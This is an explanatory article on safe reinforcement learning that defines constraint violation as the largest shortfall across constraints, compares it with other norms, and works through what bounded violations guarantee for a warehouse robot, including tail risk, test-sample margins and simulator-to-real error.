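# Measuring constraint violation by its largest component, and what a bounded violation guarantees about the safety of a learned policy

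## Constrained policies and the largest violation

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. One reward number rarely covers everything people want from the program. A self-driving car should arrive quickly but also avoid collisions, a robot has an energy budget, and a factory controller has to keep a machine within its temperature range. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often write these demands as separate numerical limits and look for the most rewarding behaviour that stays within all of them.

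A trained policy often slightly violates some of its constraints, because training uses finite data and stops after a finite time. A single constraint needs only one number to measure its violation, but a hundred constraints need a hundred numbers, some of which may be zero, and reducing them to one score loses information. The score examined here is the size of the largest violation, and it does not record the smaller ones.

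### The constrained decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, mention a wireless system that should use as little power as possible while maintaining its quality of service. We use a simplified version as an example. A transmitter serves $m$ users. The state records the condition of every radio channel, and an action sets how much power each user gets. The policy may need to choose actions at random. Suppose that full power gives a user good service, zero power gives none, and the user needs good service half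 of the time. If the channel never changes, the policy that uses the least power chooses between full and zero power with equal probability at every step.

To judge a policy, the designer picks a function $f$ that gives a score to each pair of state and action, and adds up the scores over a run:

$$V_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average over the random starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's random transitions. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less and keeps the sum over infinitely many steps finite. Some papers instead use a fixed number of steps $H$ and no discount.

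If each step scores between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, such a total can reach $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so a miss of 0.01 is only one ten-thousandth of the possible range. Multiplying the total by $1-\gamma$ gives a weighted average per step, between 0 and 1. The transmitter's numbers below are averages of this kind, so 0.9 means that the user's service scores 0.9 on average.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has one score for the reward and $m$ further scores for the requirements. Write $V_0$ for the expected total reward, $V_i$ for the expected total on constraint $i$ (its constraint value), and $b_i$ for the threshold that this value must reach. The task is

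$$\max_\pi V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge b_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

For the transmitter, $V_0$ is the power saved and $V_i$ is the service that user $i$ gets. The standard reference for the model is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) uses exactly this form.

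Each $V_i$ is an expectation, so the constraint applies to the average over runs. A user who gets perfect service in nine runs out of ten and none in the tenth has an average of 0.9, the same as a user who gets 0.9 every time.

### Thresholds to reach and limits to stay under

Much of the literature measures harm instead of service, so its constraints are upper bounds rather than lower bounds. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost $V_j^c(\pi)$ to be at most $\tau_j$ for every constraint $j$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits a single expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ with a safety threshold $d$. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) requires a vector of costs $G(\pi)$ to stay under a vector of limits $\tau$.

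The difference is only one of signs, as Li, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, note in passing. Take a cost $c_i$ with an upper limit $\tau_i$. Define a new score $u_i = -c_i$ and a new threshold $b_i = -\tau_i$. Sums and expectations carry the minus sign through, so the expected total of $u_i$ is minus the expected total of $c_i$, and

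$$V_{u_i}(\pi) \ge b_i \iff -V_{c_i}(\pi) \ge -\tau_i \iff V_{c_i}(\pi) \le \tau_i.$$

Changing from utilities to costs also leaves the size of a violation unchanged, since $b_i - V_{u_i}(\pi) = V_{c_i}(\pi) - \tau_i$. A shortfall of 0.05 in service in one paper can therefore appear as an excess of 0.05 in cost in another.

Some proofs need scores between 0 and 1, so the scores can't be negative. These proofs can use $u_i = 1 - c_i$. A score of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the threshold becomes $b_i = 1/(1-\gamma) - \tau_i$. The constant $1/(1-\gamma)$ cancels in the difference $b_i - V_{u_i}(\pi)$.

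Papers also differ in the sign of the terms containing Lagrange multipliers, the non-negative weights that many training methods put on the constraints. The training objective adds $\lambda_i (V_i - b_i)$ to the reward in the 2021 paper by Li and colleagues, and subtracts $\lambda (J_c - d)$ from it in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Both terms lower the objective when the policy violates the constraint.

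### Defining the largest violation

The shortfall on constraint $i$ is $b_i - V_i(\pi)$ if that number is positive, and zero if the policy meets the constraint. The largest violation is the maximum of the shortfalls:

$$\mathrm{Viol}(\pi) = \max_{i=1,\dots,m} \max\{0,\; b_i - V_i(\pi)\}.$$

Suppose the transmitter has three users with thresholds 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and a policy gives them 0.88, 0.97 and 0.75. The differences $b_i - V_i$ are 0.02, −0.07 and 0.05. The shortfalls are 0.02, 0 and 0.05, so the largest violation is 0.05.

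Replacing negative differences by zero matters in this example because the three raw differences add up to zero. An analyst who summed them would find nothing wrong with a policy that underserves two users out of three, because the middle user's surplus cancels the others' deficits. The same problem comes up over time, when a learner runs one policy after another. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a "hard" measure of violation, under which a surplus in one training episode cannot offset a deficit in another.

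Li and colleagues state the definition in their 2026 paper in its cost form,

$$\mathrm{Violation}(\pi) = \max_{j} \left[ V_j^c(\pi) - \tau_j \right]^+,$$

where $[x]^+$ means $\max\{0, x\}$. A policy is safe, in their sense, exactly when this number is zero. They want zero for every policy that their learner executes, which they achieve with high probability by starting from a policy already known to be safe. A weaker demand is common elsewhere: fix a tolerance $\epsilon \ge 0$ and ask for $\mathrm{Viol}(\pi) \le \epsilon$. A policy that passes is $\epsilon$-feasible.

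The largest violation does not measure reward. A transmitter that sends at full power all day may have a largest violation of zero but still run up a very high electricity bill. Theorists therefore usually also bound the optimality gap $V_0^* - V_0(\pi)$, where $V_0^*$ is the best reward that a fully compliant policy can get. The gap can be negative, because a policy that breaks a constraint may earn more reward than any policy that satisfies them all. High reward alone is therefore weak evidence of a good policy in this setting.

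### Why it is an infinity norm

A norm is a function that assigns a size to a vector, which is a list of numbers. *CPSC 540 Notes on Norms* (Schmidt, 2019) gives three conditions for a norm. Only the zero vector has size zero. Multiplying a vector by a number $\alpha$ multiplies its size by $|\alpha|$. The size of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their sizes, which is the triangle inequality.

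Three norms cover most uses:

$$\|x\|_1 = \sum_i |x_i|, \qquad \|x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \|x\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i|.$$

Driscoll and Braun, in *Vector and matrix norms*, compute three norms of the vector $(2, -3, 1, -1)$. Its 1-norm is 7, its 2-norm (the ordinary Euclidean length) is $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.87, and its infinity norm is 3. The infinity norm gets its name from the $p$-norms, which raise the absolute value of each entry to the power $p$, add the results, and take the $p$-th root. As $p$ grows, the largest absolute value dominates the sum, and the $p$-norm approaches it. For the shortfalls $(0.02, 0, 0.05)$, the $p$-norm at $p = 10$ is already 0.05 to five decimal places.

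The largest violation is the infinity norm of the vector of shortfalls. Negative differences must be set to zero before taking the norm. The infinity norm of the raw differences $(0.02, -0.07, 0.05)$ is 0.07, which comes from the user who got better service than the contract required, whereas the largest violation is 0.05. $\mathrm{Viol}$ is not a norm of the raw differences, because it is zero for every policy that meets all the thresholds, even one that exceeds them, and a norm is zero only for the zero vector.

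### Three readings of the same bound

For any $\epsilon \ge 0$, the statement $\mathrm{Viol}(\pi) \le \epsilon$ is equivalent to each of these:

1. The policy misses every constraint by at most $\epsilon$.
2. The policy satisfies the problem in which every threshold $b_i$ has become $b_i - \epsilon$.
3. The vector of constraint values $(V_1(\pi), \dots, V_m(\pi))$ lies within $\epsilon$, coordinate by coordinate, of some point in the allowed region $K = \{v : v_i \ge b_i \text{ for all } i\}$.

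The maximum of a finite list is at most $\epsilon$ exactly when every entry is, so $\mathrm{Viol}(\pi) \le \epsilon$ exactly when each shortfall $\max\{0, b_i - V_i(\pi)\}$ is at most $\epsilon$. Because $\epsilon$ is not negative, this holds exactly when $b_i - V_i(\pi) \le \epsilon$ for every $i$, which rearranges to the loosened constraint $V_i(\pi) \ge b_i - \epsilon$.

Suppose the loosened constraints hold, and let $v_i = \max\{V_i(\pi), b_i\}$. The point $v$ is in the allowed region $K$ because no coordinate is below its threshold. It differs from the policy's vector by $\max\{0, b_i - V_i(\pi)\}$ in coordinate $i$, which is at most $\epsilon$. Conversely, suppose some $v$ in $K$ is within $\epsilon$ of the policy's vector in every coordinate. Then $V_i(\pi) \ge v_i - \epsilon \ge b_i - \epsilon$, so the loosened constraints hold.

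Authors tend to use whichever version suits their proof. Buckley and colleagues define "relaxed feasibility" without a norm, requiring $V_i(\pi) \ge b_i - \epsilon$ for every $i$ and a reward within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Loosened thresholds are also the easiest version to explain to the people affected by the result. If the contract requires 0.90 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the user has to decide whether 0.85 would be acceptable, and for some requirements it will not be.

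In the geometric version, the region $K$ may contain no list of numbers that a policy can actually produce. For example, if two users share one channel and their service levels add up to at most 1, no policy can give each of them the required 0.55. An equal split gives both 0.50, so its largest violation is only 0.05 even though the two constraints can't be met together. Theorists normally exclude such cases by assumption. For example, Li and colleagues adopt the Slater condition in their 2026 paper, which requires that some policy meet every constraint with room to spare.

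### Largest shortfall, Euclidean length and sum

Other authors apply a different norm to the same vector of shortfalls, so "constraint violation at most $\epsilon$" means different things in different papers. In 2021 Li and colleagues defined an $\epsilon$-optimal policy as one whose optimality gap is at most $\epsilon$ and whose shortfalls sum to at most $\epsilon$. Gladin and colleagues keep the rest of that definition but require the Euclidean length of the shortfall vector to be at most $\epsilon$.

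For a vector $s$ of $m$ shortfalls the three measures always come in the same order:

$$\|s\|_\infty \le \|s\|_2 \le \|s\|_1 \le m\,\|s\|_\infty.$$

The square of the largest shortfall is one of the terms under the root in $\|s\|_2$, and the other terms cannot be negative, so $\|s\|_\infty \le \|s\|_2$. Expanding $\|s\|_1^2$ gives all the squares $s_i^2$ plus products $s_i s_j$ that are zero or positive, so $\|s\|_2 \le \|s\|_1$. The sum of $m$ shortfalls is at most $m$ times the largest, so $\|s\|_1 \le m\,\|s\|_\infty$. Schmidt also lists tighter factors between neighboring norms in this chain: $\|s\|_2 \le \sqrt{m}\,\|s\|_\infty$ and $\|s\|_1 \le \sqrt{m}\,\|s\|_2$.

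These gaps can be wide. If the transmitter has 100 users and misses every threshold by 0.01, the largest violation is 0.01, the Euclidean length is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.0001} = 0.1$, and the sum is 1. The table compares this policy with three others.

| Shortfalls among 100 users | Largest | Euclidean length | Sum | Thresholds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 users short by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
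| One user short by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| One user short by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Two users short by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |

A largest violation of 0.01 doesn't show whether the policy falls short for one user or for all of them. The sum of the violations doesn't distinguish many small shortfalls from a few large ones. With 100 users, the sum is 1 if everyone gets 0.01 less than promised, but also if two users promised 0.90 each get 0.50 less. The Euclidean length gives more weight to large shortfalls, but it still depends on both their size and their number. It is 0.1 whether all 100 users get 0.01 less than promised or a single user gets 0.1 less.

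The number of missed thresholds adds information that the largest violation omits. Mathematicians sometimes call this count the zero "norm", with quotation marks because halving every shortfall would halve a true norm but leaves the count unchanged. The count is a poor measure by itself because it ignores the size of each miss, so a miss of 0.0001 counts as much as a miss of 0.5.

A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in another, but the bound may be looser. If the sum of the shortfalls is at most $\epsilon$, the largest shortfall is also at most $\epsilon$. If only the largest shortfall is known to be at most $\epsilon$, the sum over $m$ constraints may be as high as $m\epsilon$, so keeping the sum within $\epsilon$ requires reducing the largest shortfall to $\epsilon/m$. With 100 constraints, that tolerance is 100 times smaller. According to Li and colleagues (2021), earlier training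 methods need a number of steps that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so they would need 10,000 times as many steps to reach it.

Gladin and colleagues compare their method with the 2021 method in a table that uses a single $\epsilon$ for accuracy, even though the two papers define violation by different norms. The mismatch probably matters little here, because the two norms differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ constraints, their method is intended for problems with few constraints, and its step count depends only logarithmically on $\epsilon$. The mismatch would be worth checking for a slower method with hundreds of constraints.

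The choice of units also affects all three norms. Buckley and colleagues keep every constraint's score between 0 and 1 per step, so a shortfall of 0.05 is the same fraction of the scale on each constraint. Gladin and colleagues let each score have its own maximum. If one requirement is a service level between 0 and 1 and another is a delay of up to 500 milliseconds, the largest violation will nearly always be in the delay, simply because it is measured in milliseconds. To correct for this, one can choose a tolerance $t_i$ for each constraint and divide both $V_i$ and $b_i$ by it. A largest violation of at most 1 then means that the policy misses each constraint by no more than that constraint's tolerance.

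The choice of norm depends on whether the harms add up. If each constraint protects a different person or guards against a different kind of accident, small misses on many constraints do not make up for a large miss on one, so the maximum is the natural choice. If all the shortfalls draw on a shared resource, the sum is the better measure. For example, if a compensation fund pays users in proportion to the service they lost, its owner pays as much for 100 misses of 0.01 as for two of 0.5.

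## A warehouse robot with three requirements

The transmitter's users all had the same kind of requirement, measured on the same scale. Many machines must meet different kinds of requirements, and a made-up example shows what the largest violation means for them. A robot moves shelves around a warehouse, and each shift counts as one run. The operator wants the probability of a collision-free shift to be at least 0.99, the average battery charge at the end of a shift to be at least 0.20 of a full charge, and the average fraction of aisles that stay clear to be at least 0.95.

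| Requirement | Threshold | Achieved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision-free shift | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.005 |
| Mean battery reserve | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Mean share of aisles kept clear | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 |

Each requirement fits the form $V_i(\pi) \ge b_i$. For collisions, a shift scores 1 if the robot hits nothing and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the probability of a shift without collisions. The largest violation is 0.02, on the battery requirement.

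### One tolerance for three requirements

Suppose the operator accepts any policy whose largest violation is at most $\epsilon = 0.02$. This robot passes, but so would one whose chance of a collision during a shift is 0.03 instead of the permitted 0.01. Over 250 shifts a year, that robot would average 7.5 shifts with a collision instead of 2.5. The same violation of 0.02 on the battery requirement means returning with 18% charge instead of 20%, which probably wouldn't matter.

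All three scores already lie between 0 and 1, so a common range does not solve the problem. One remedy is to divide each shortfall by the amount specified in the contract. The contract allows a collision chance of 0.01, and the robot exceeds it by 0.005, so the scaled shortfall is $0.005/0.01 = 0.5$. The contract requires a battery reserve of 0.20, and the robot misses it by 0.02, which gives $0.02/0.20 = 0.1$. The collision requirement is now the worst constraint, because collision risk is 50% above its limit while the battery reserve is only 10% too low.

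This scaling requires judgement because the same requirement can be written with different thresholds. "At least 99% clean shifts" and "at most 1% of shifts with a collision" are equivalent, but dividing the collision shortfall by 0.99 gives a result 99 times smaller than dividing it by 0.01. An engineer who used 0.99 would get $0.005/0.99$, about 0.005, and the battery would again look worst.

A cleaner method is to divide each violation by a tolerance the operator sets for that requirement, as with service levels and delays. If the operator can accept an extra collision chance of 0.001, a battery shortfall of 0.02 and a shortfall of 0.05 in clear aisles, the robot's three ratios are 5, 1 and 0. Its collision violation is five times what the operator will accept, and it only just passes on the battery. Dividing by zero is impossible, so a requirement with zero tolerance needs a separate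 check.

Units and tolerances matter only when $\epsilon$ is positive. Li and colleagues require zero violation, which needs no scaling because dividing a shortfall by a positive number never changes whether it is zero.

Separate tolerances also help with a common trick. If a training method guarantees only $\epsilon$-feasibility, the designer can raise every threshold by $\epsilon$ before training, so that a policy that misses the raised thresholds by $\epsilon$ still meets the original ones. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this kind of tightening for their own method. With a uniform $\epsilon$ of 0.02, however, the robot's collision threshold becomes 1.01, and no probability can reach that. With a tolerance of 0.005 for collisions alone it becomes 0.995, which is demanding but possible. (Mixing in a safer policy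 is another way to repair a small violation.)

### Average cost and the worst runs

Only the collision requirement limits how often something bad happens. The other two limit averages, so they allow some very bad runs, as the transmitter's service levels do.

Suppose the operator also puts a limit of 25 on the mean cost of damaged goods per shift. Under one policy, this cost is 0 in 95% of shifts and 500 in the other 5%, so the mean is 25. The policy's violation of this limit is zero, even though the cost in 5% of shifts is 20 times the limit.

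In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) look for this pattern in trained policies. They use the same limit of 25 on simulated robots and compare the mean cost with the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. For the constructed policy, that average is 250, since half of the worst tenth of shifts cost 500 each and the other half cost nothing. On PointPush1, a simulated navigation task, policies trained with a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted had a mean cost of 20, within the limit, but an average cost of 204 over the worst tenth of runs.

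Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of runs can average at most ten times the overall mean. The tail average of 204 is at that maximum for a mean of about 20, allowing for rounding, so nearly all the cost fell in the worst tenth of runs. These estimates are rough because they come from three training runs with 100 test runs each, and the tail average varied widely between training runs. The pattern isn't universal, since the same method kept the tail average within the limit in every training run on three of four simulated locomotion tasks.

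What does a limit on the mean imply for a single run? For a cost $C$ that is never negative and any level $a > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.$$

The cost $C$ is at least $a$ in runs with $C \ge a$ and at least 0 in all other runs, so its mean is at least $a$ times the probability that $C \ge a$. If the policy exceeds a mean limit $\tau$ by at most $\epsilon$, the mean is at most $\tau + \epsilon$, and therefore $\Pr(C \ge a) \le (\tau + \epsilon)/a$.

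If the mean cost per shift is at most 25, the chance of a shift with a cost of 500 or more is at most 0.05. The constructed policy reaches that bound, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. The chance of a cost of 50 or more can be as high as one half. For a cost of 25 or more, the inequality gives a bound of 1, which is no restriction. A policy with a cost of 25.02 in 99.9% of shifts and zero in the rest has a mean just under 25, so it meets the limit on average but exceeds it in nearly every shift.

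The size of $\epsilon$ hardly matters here. An excess of 0.02 over a limit of 25 moves the bound at 500 from 0.05 to 0.05004. A designer worried about shifts far above the limit would do better to lower $\tau$ or constrain something other than the mean. The average over the worst tenth of shifts is at most ten times the overall mean, so a mean of at most 2.5 would keep that average at 25 or less.

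Markov's inequality needs non-negative costs. If a shift could earn a credit, a policy might cost 1,000 in half of its shifts and earn 1,000 in the others, with a mean of zero. The battery reserve $R$ lies between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies to the missing charge $1 - R$:

$$\Pr(R \le 0.05) = \Pr(1 - R \ge 0.95) \le \frac{1 - 0.18}{0.95} \approx 0.86.$$

A robot with a mean reserve of 0.18 could therefore end 86% of its shifts with only 5% charge and the rest with a full battery. Meeting the requirement in full, with a mean of 0.20, would lower this worst-case share only to 84%. If the operator is mainly worried about the robot running out of charge in an aisle, the mean reserve is the wrong quantity to constrain.

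Many theorems in this field hold "with high probability", which is easy to mistake for a statement about individual runs of a policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy chosen for execution meets a limit on its expected cost. A learner could satisfy that theorem and still produce the policy that incurs a cost of 500 in one shift out of twenty.

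### Limits on the probability of a failure

Ganai, Gong and colleagues consider a cost budget insufficient for hard constraints such as collision avoidance. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they use the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. That probability is 1 if the robot is in an unsafe state now, and otherwise it is the average of the same probability over the possible next states, so a program can learn it step by step from experience. Others impose limits at each step, including Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*.

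When the constraint value is itself the probability of a good event, the meaning of $\epsilon$ is direct. The requirement is $\Pr(\text{no collision}) \ge b$. If the policy misses it by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le 1 - b + \epsilon.$$

The bound applies to each shift and does not rely on a Markov-type inequality. For the robot, with $b = 0.99$ and an actual shortfall of 0.005, the collision chance is 0.015.

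An expected cost can also give such a guarantee if the designer chooses the cost well. In an argument given by Mestres and colleagues, each unsafe step costs 1 and each safe step costs 0, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps in the run. A run with any unsafe step has a total of at least 1, so by Markov's inequality with $a = 1$ the probability of an unsafe run is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If the policy keeps that expected number at or below 0.01, each run has at most a 1% chance of containing an unsafe step.

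The converse does not hold. A robot that gets stuck against a shelf for 100 steps in 1% of its shifts, and is otherwise safe, has an expected total of 1 unsafe step per shift. That is 100 times the limit of 0.01, even though 99% of its shifts have no unsafe steps. The expected-cost version is therefore a sufficient but not necessary condition, and sometimes a very strict one.

Discounting weakens the argument, because an unsafe step late in the run adds less than 1 to the total. For a run of 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the correction calculated by Mestres and colleagues multiplies the bound on the failure probability by about 30, so a nominal 1% becomes 30%. The last step counts less than a hundredth as much as the first, and a policy could put all its collisions near the end. The designer can tighten the limit to compensate, but that makes the policy more cautious throughout.

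Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a small drone on expected costs, even though their theory covers the probability constraint directly. When they used the all-or-nothing score for a whole run, learning tended to stall. They suspect that the signal was too sparse. A cost at every step gives the program much more to learn from.

### Several failures at once

An operator who limits three kinds of failure separately may care most about the chance that a shift goes wrong in any way. Let $F_i$ be the event that requirement $i$ fails during a shift, and suppose the policy must keep $\Pr(F_i) \le 1 - b_i$ for each of $m$ requirements. If its largest violation is at most $\epsilon$, then $\Pr(F_i) \le 1 - b_i + \epsilon$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound, so

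$$\Pr(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \le \sum_{i=1}^m (1 - b_i) + m\epsilon.$$

The tolerance enters $m$ times.

The robot's battery and aisle requirements limit averages, so the formula does not apply to them. Suppose the operator replaces them with limits on events. The battery must never run out, and no aisle must ever be fully blocked, each with probability at least 0.99. If the policy meets all three requirements, the chance of a bad shift is at most 0.03. If it misses all three thresholds by 0.02, each failure has probability 0.03, and the chance of a bad shift can reach 0.09, an increase of $3 \times 0.02$.

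The chance of at least one failure reaches 0.09 only if the failures never coincide. If they are independent, the chance is $1 - 0.97^3$, about 0.087, and if all three always happen together, it is 0.03. Independent failures are usually nearly as bad as the worst case when each one is rare. With 50 requirements and the same $\epsilon$, the extra term is 1, so the bound is useless.

The operator can deal with this by dividing the tolerance by $m$, or by adding one more constraint on the event that the whole shift goes well. The added constraint is less conservative when failures tend to coincide, because dividing by $m$ relies on the union bound, which counts a shift with three failures three times. But the operator can't tell from the added constraint which requirement failed.

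### Estimating the violation from test runs

So far the constraint values were simply given. In practice an engineer runs the robot for $n$ shifts and averages the scores, which gives an estimate $\hat V_i$ of each $V_i$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the runs are independent, then for any $t > 0$

$$\Pr(\hat V_i - V_i \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Only this direction matters for safety, because the danger is an estimate that makes the policy look better than it is. By the union bound, the chance that any of the $m$ estimates is too high by $t$ or more is at most $m e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a permitted error probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

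$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every true value satisfies $V_i \ge \hat V_i - t$. Every true shortfall is then at most the measured shortfall plus $t$, so the largest true violation is at most the largest measured violation plus $t$.

For three constraints, 10,000 test shifts and 95% confidence, the margin is $t = \sqrt{\ln(60)/20000}$, or about 0.014. If the numbers in the robot's table came from such a test, its true largest violation would be at most 0.034. The number of constraints has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. With 300 constraints, the margin would be 0.021. Reducing the margin to 0.001 for the three constraints, however, would take about two million shifts.

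A margin of 0.014 is large next to a permitted collision chance of 0.01. The measured chance of a clean shift was 0.985, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a true chance of only about 0.971, which allows a collision chance of up to 0.029. This bound is loose because the inequality covers any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, and a rare yes-or-no event varies much less than the most variable of those distributions. A calculation based on the binomial distribution, at the same confidence for each constraint, gives a collision chance of at most about 0.018.

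Tests on real machines are far smaller. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that practical limits often restrict robot manipulation tests to between 10 and 60 trials. At 60 trials, Hoeffding's margin for three constraints is 0.18. Even if a robot never fails in a test that small, its failure probability could still be substantial. A robot that fails with probability $p$ completes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly $3/n$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the bound as 5.8% after 50 trials. To show a collision chance below 1% at the same confidence level, the warehouse robot would need 299 shifts without a collision.

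The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that when testing robot hands, the sample size for a claim about unseen objects is the number of objects tested, however many times the robot tried each one. Similarly, for a claim about new warehouses, ten thousand shifts in five warehouses give a sample size of five.

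The engineer must also choose the policy without looking at the test results. If she trains 20 policies, tests each on 10,000 shifts and keeps the one with the best score, the union bound has to cover 60 estimates instead of three, and the margin grows from 0.014 to 0.019. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) consider a robot that gets new policies indefinitely, with a test before each update. If every test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the union bound on the chance of ever passing one reaches 100% after 20 tests. They instead fix a total error budget $\alpha$ for the robot's whole life. In the simplest version, test number $k$ (counting from zero) gets a share of $\alpha/((k+1)(k+2))$. The shares are $\alpha/2$, $\alpha/6$, $\alpha/12$ and so on, and never add up to more than $\alpha$, however many tests follow. Because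 the shares shrink, later tests need more data to pass a policy.

### Why the measured maximum tends to be too high

Even if each $\hat V_i$ is right on average, the largest violation computed from these estimates is too high on average. Suppose a policy meets every threshold exactly, so its true violation is zero, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the truth. With three independent estimates, the measured violation is zero only if none falls below its threshold, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is positive, and no negative errors balance it because the measure can't go below zero.

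The effect grows with the number of constraints. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the measured violation of this fully compliant policy averages about 0.009 with three constraints and about 0.025 with a hundred.

The general argument takes two steps. Write $s_i$ for the true shortfall on constraint $i$ and $\hat s_i = \max\{0, b_i - \hat V_i\}$ for the measured one. Cutting off negative values can only raise an average, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat s_i] \ge s_i$. The maximum over all constraints is at least as large as any single entry in every test, so its average is at least $\mathbb{E}[\hat s_i]$ for every $i$. Choosing the constraint with the largest true shortfall gives

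$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat s_i\big] \ge \max_i s_i.$$

For one fixed policy, then, the bias makes the robot look less safe than it is, which is the harmless direction. The margin $t$ is still needed because a single test can, by chance, measure too small a violation. Selection has the opposite effect to the bias, because an engineer who picks the policy with the smallest measured violation out of many will tend to pick one whose errors made it look safer, and its true violation may well be larger than measured.

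### From the simulator to the warehouse

Sampling noise shrinks with more runs, but a wrong simulator stays wrong. An inequality that makes no assumption about the source of the error covers both. Let $\hat V_i$ be any estimates at all, from test runs, a simulator or a learned cost model, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{Viol}}$ be the largest violation computed from them. Then

$$\mathrm{Viol}(\pi) \le \widehat{\mathrm{Viol}}(\pi) + \max_i |\hat V_i - V_i|.$$

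To prove it, call the largest error $e$ and split the difference for any constraint $i$:

$$b_i - V_i = (b_i - \hat V_i) + (\hat V_i - V_i) \le \widehat{\mathrm{Viol}}(\pi) + e.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so it also bounds $\max\{0, b_i - V_i\}$. This holds for every $i$, and therefore for the maximum.

Suppose the warehouse robot passed all its tests in simulation, with a 0.992 chance of avoiding collisions, a mean battery reserve of 0.21 and 0.96 of the aisles clear, so its measured violation was zero. In the real warehouse, the values are those in the table: 0.985, 0.18 and 0.97. The errors are 0.007, 0.03 and 0.01, so the inequality allows a true violation of up to 0.03, while the actual violation is 0.02. The bound is loose by 0.01 because the simulated battery reserve was 0.01 above its threshold, and $\widehat{\mathrm{Viol}}$ does not count surpluses. An engineer who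 has an error bound for each constraint should subtract it from that constraint's own estimate. For the battery, this gives $0.21 - 0.03 = 0.18$, which is below the 0.20 threshold by exactly the true shortfall of 0.02.

A million simulated shifts would cut the sampling margin to about 0.0014 and leave the battery error at 0.03. The hard part is to bound that error without trying the robot in the warehouse. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove an upper bound on the real expected cost of a policy trained in many randomised versions of a simulator:

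$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, D.$$

$D$ is the average distance between the simulator's and the real world's distributions of the next state, over the situations the policy visits in simulation. $L$ measures how steeply the expected future cost changes with the state. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ appears because an error in one step carries over into all later steps, and it equals 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

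Nobody knows $D$ before deployment. As and colleagues replace it with a measure of how much the randomised simulators' predictions of the next state differ. They add a multiple of this measure to the cost during training, so that the policy avoids situations where the predictions differ. But if every simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the predictions may be similar and all wrong, and the proof excludes such cases by assuming a bounded mismatch. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a similar bound, in which the deployed cost is at most the limit plus a constant times the error in identifying the real environment. That error comes from having too little real data.

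The error also depends on the policy, and training can increase it. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes a policy that found a quick route to its goal in simulation and got stuck when it tried the same move in the real world. A program that searches for high reward will find the situations where the simulator overestimates it. A simulator that was accurate for last year's cautious policy may therefore be inaccurate for its replacement.

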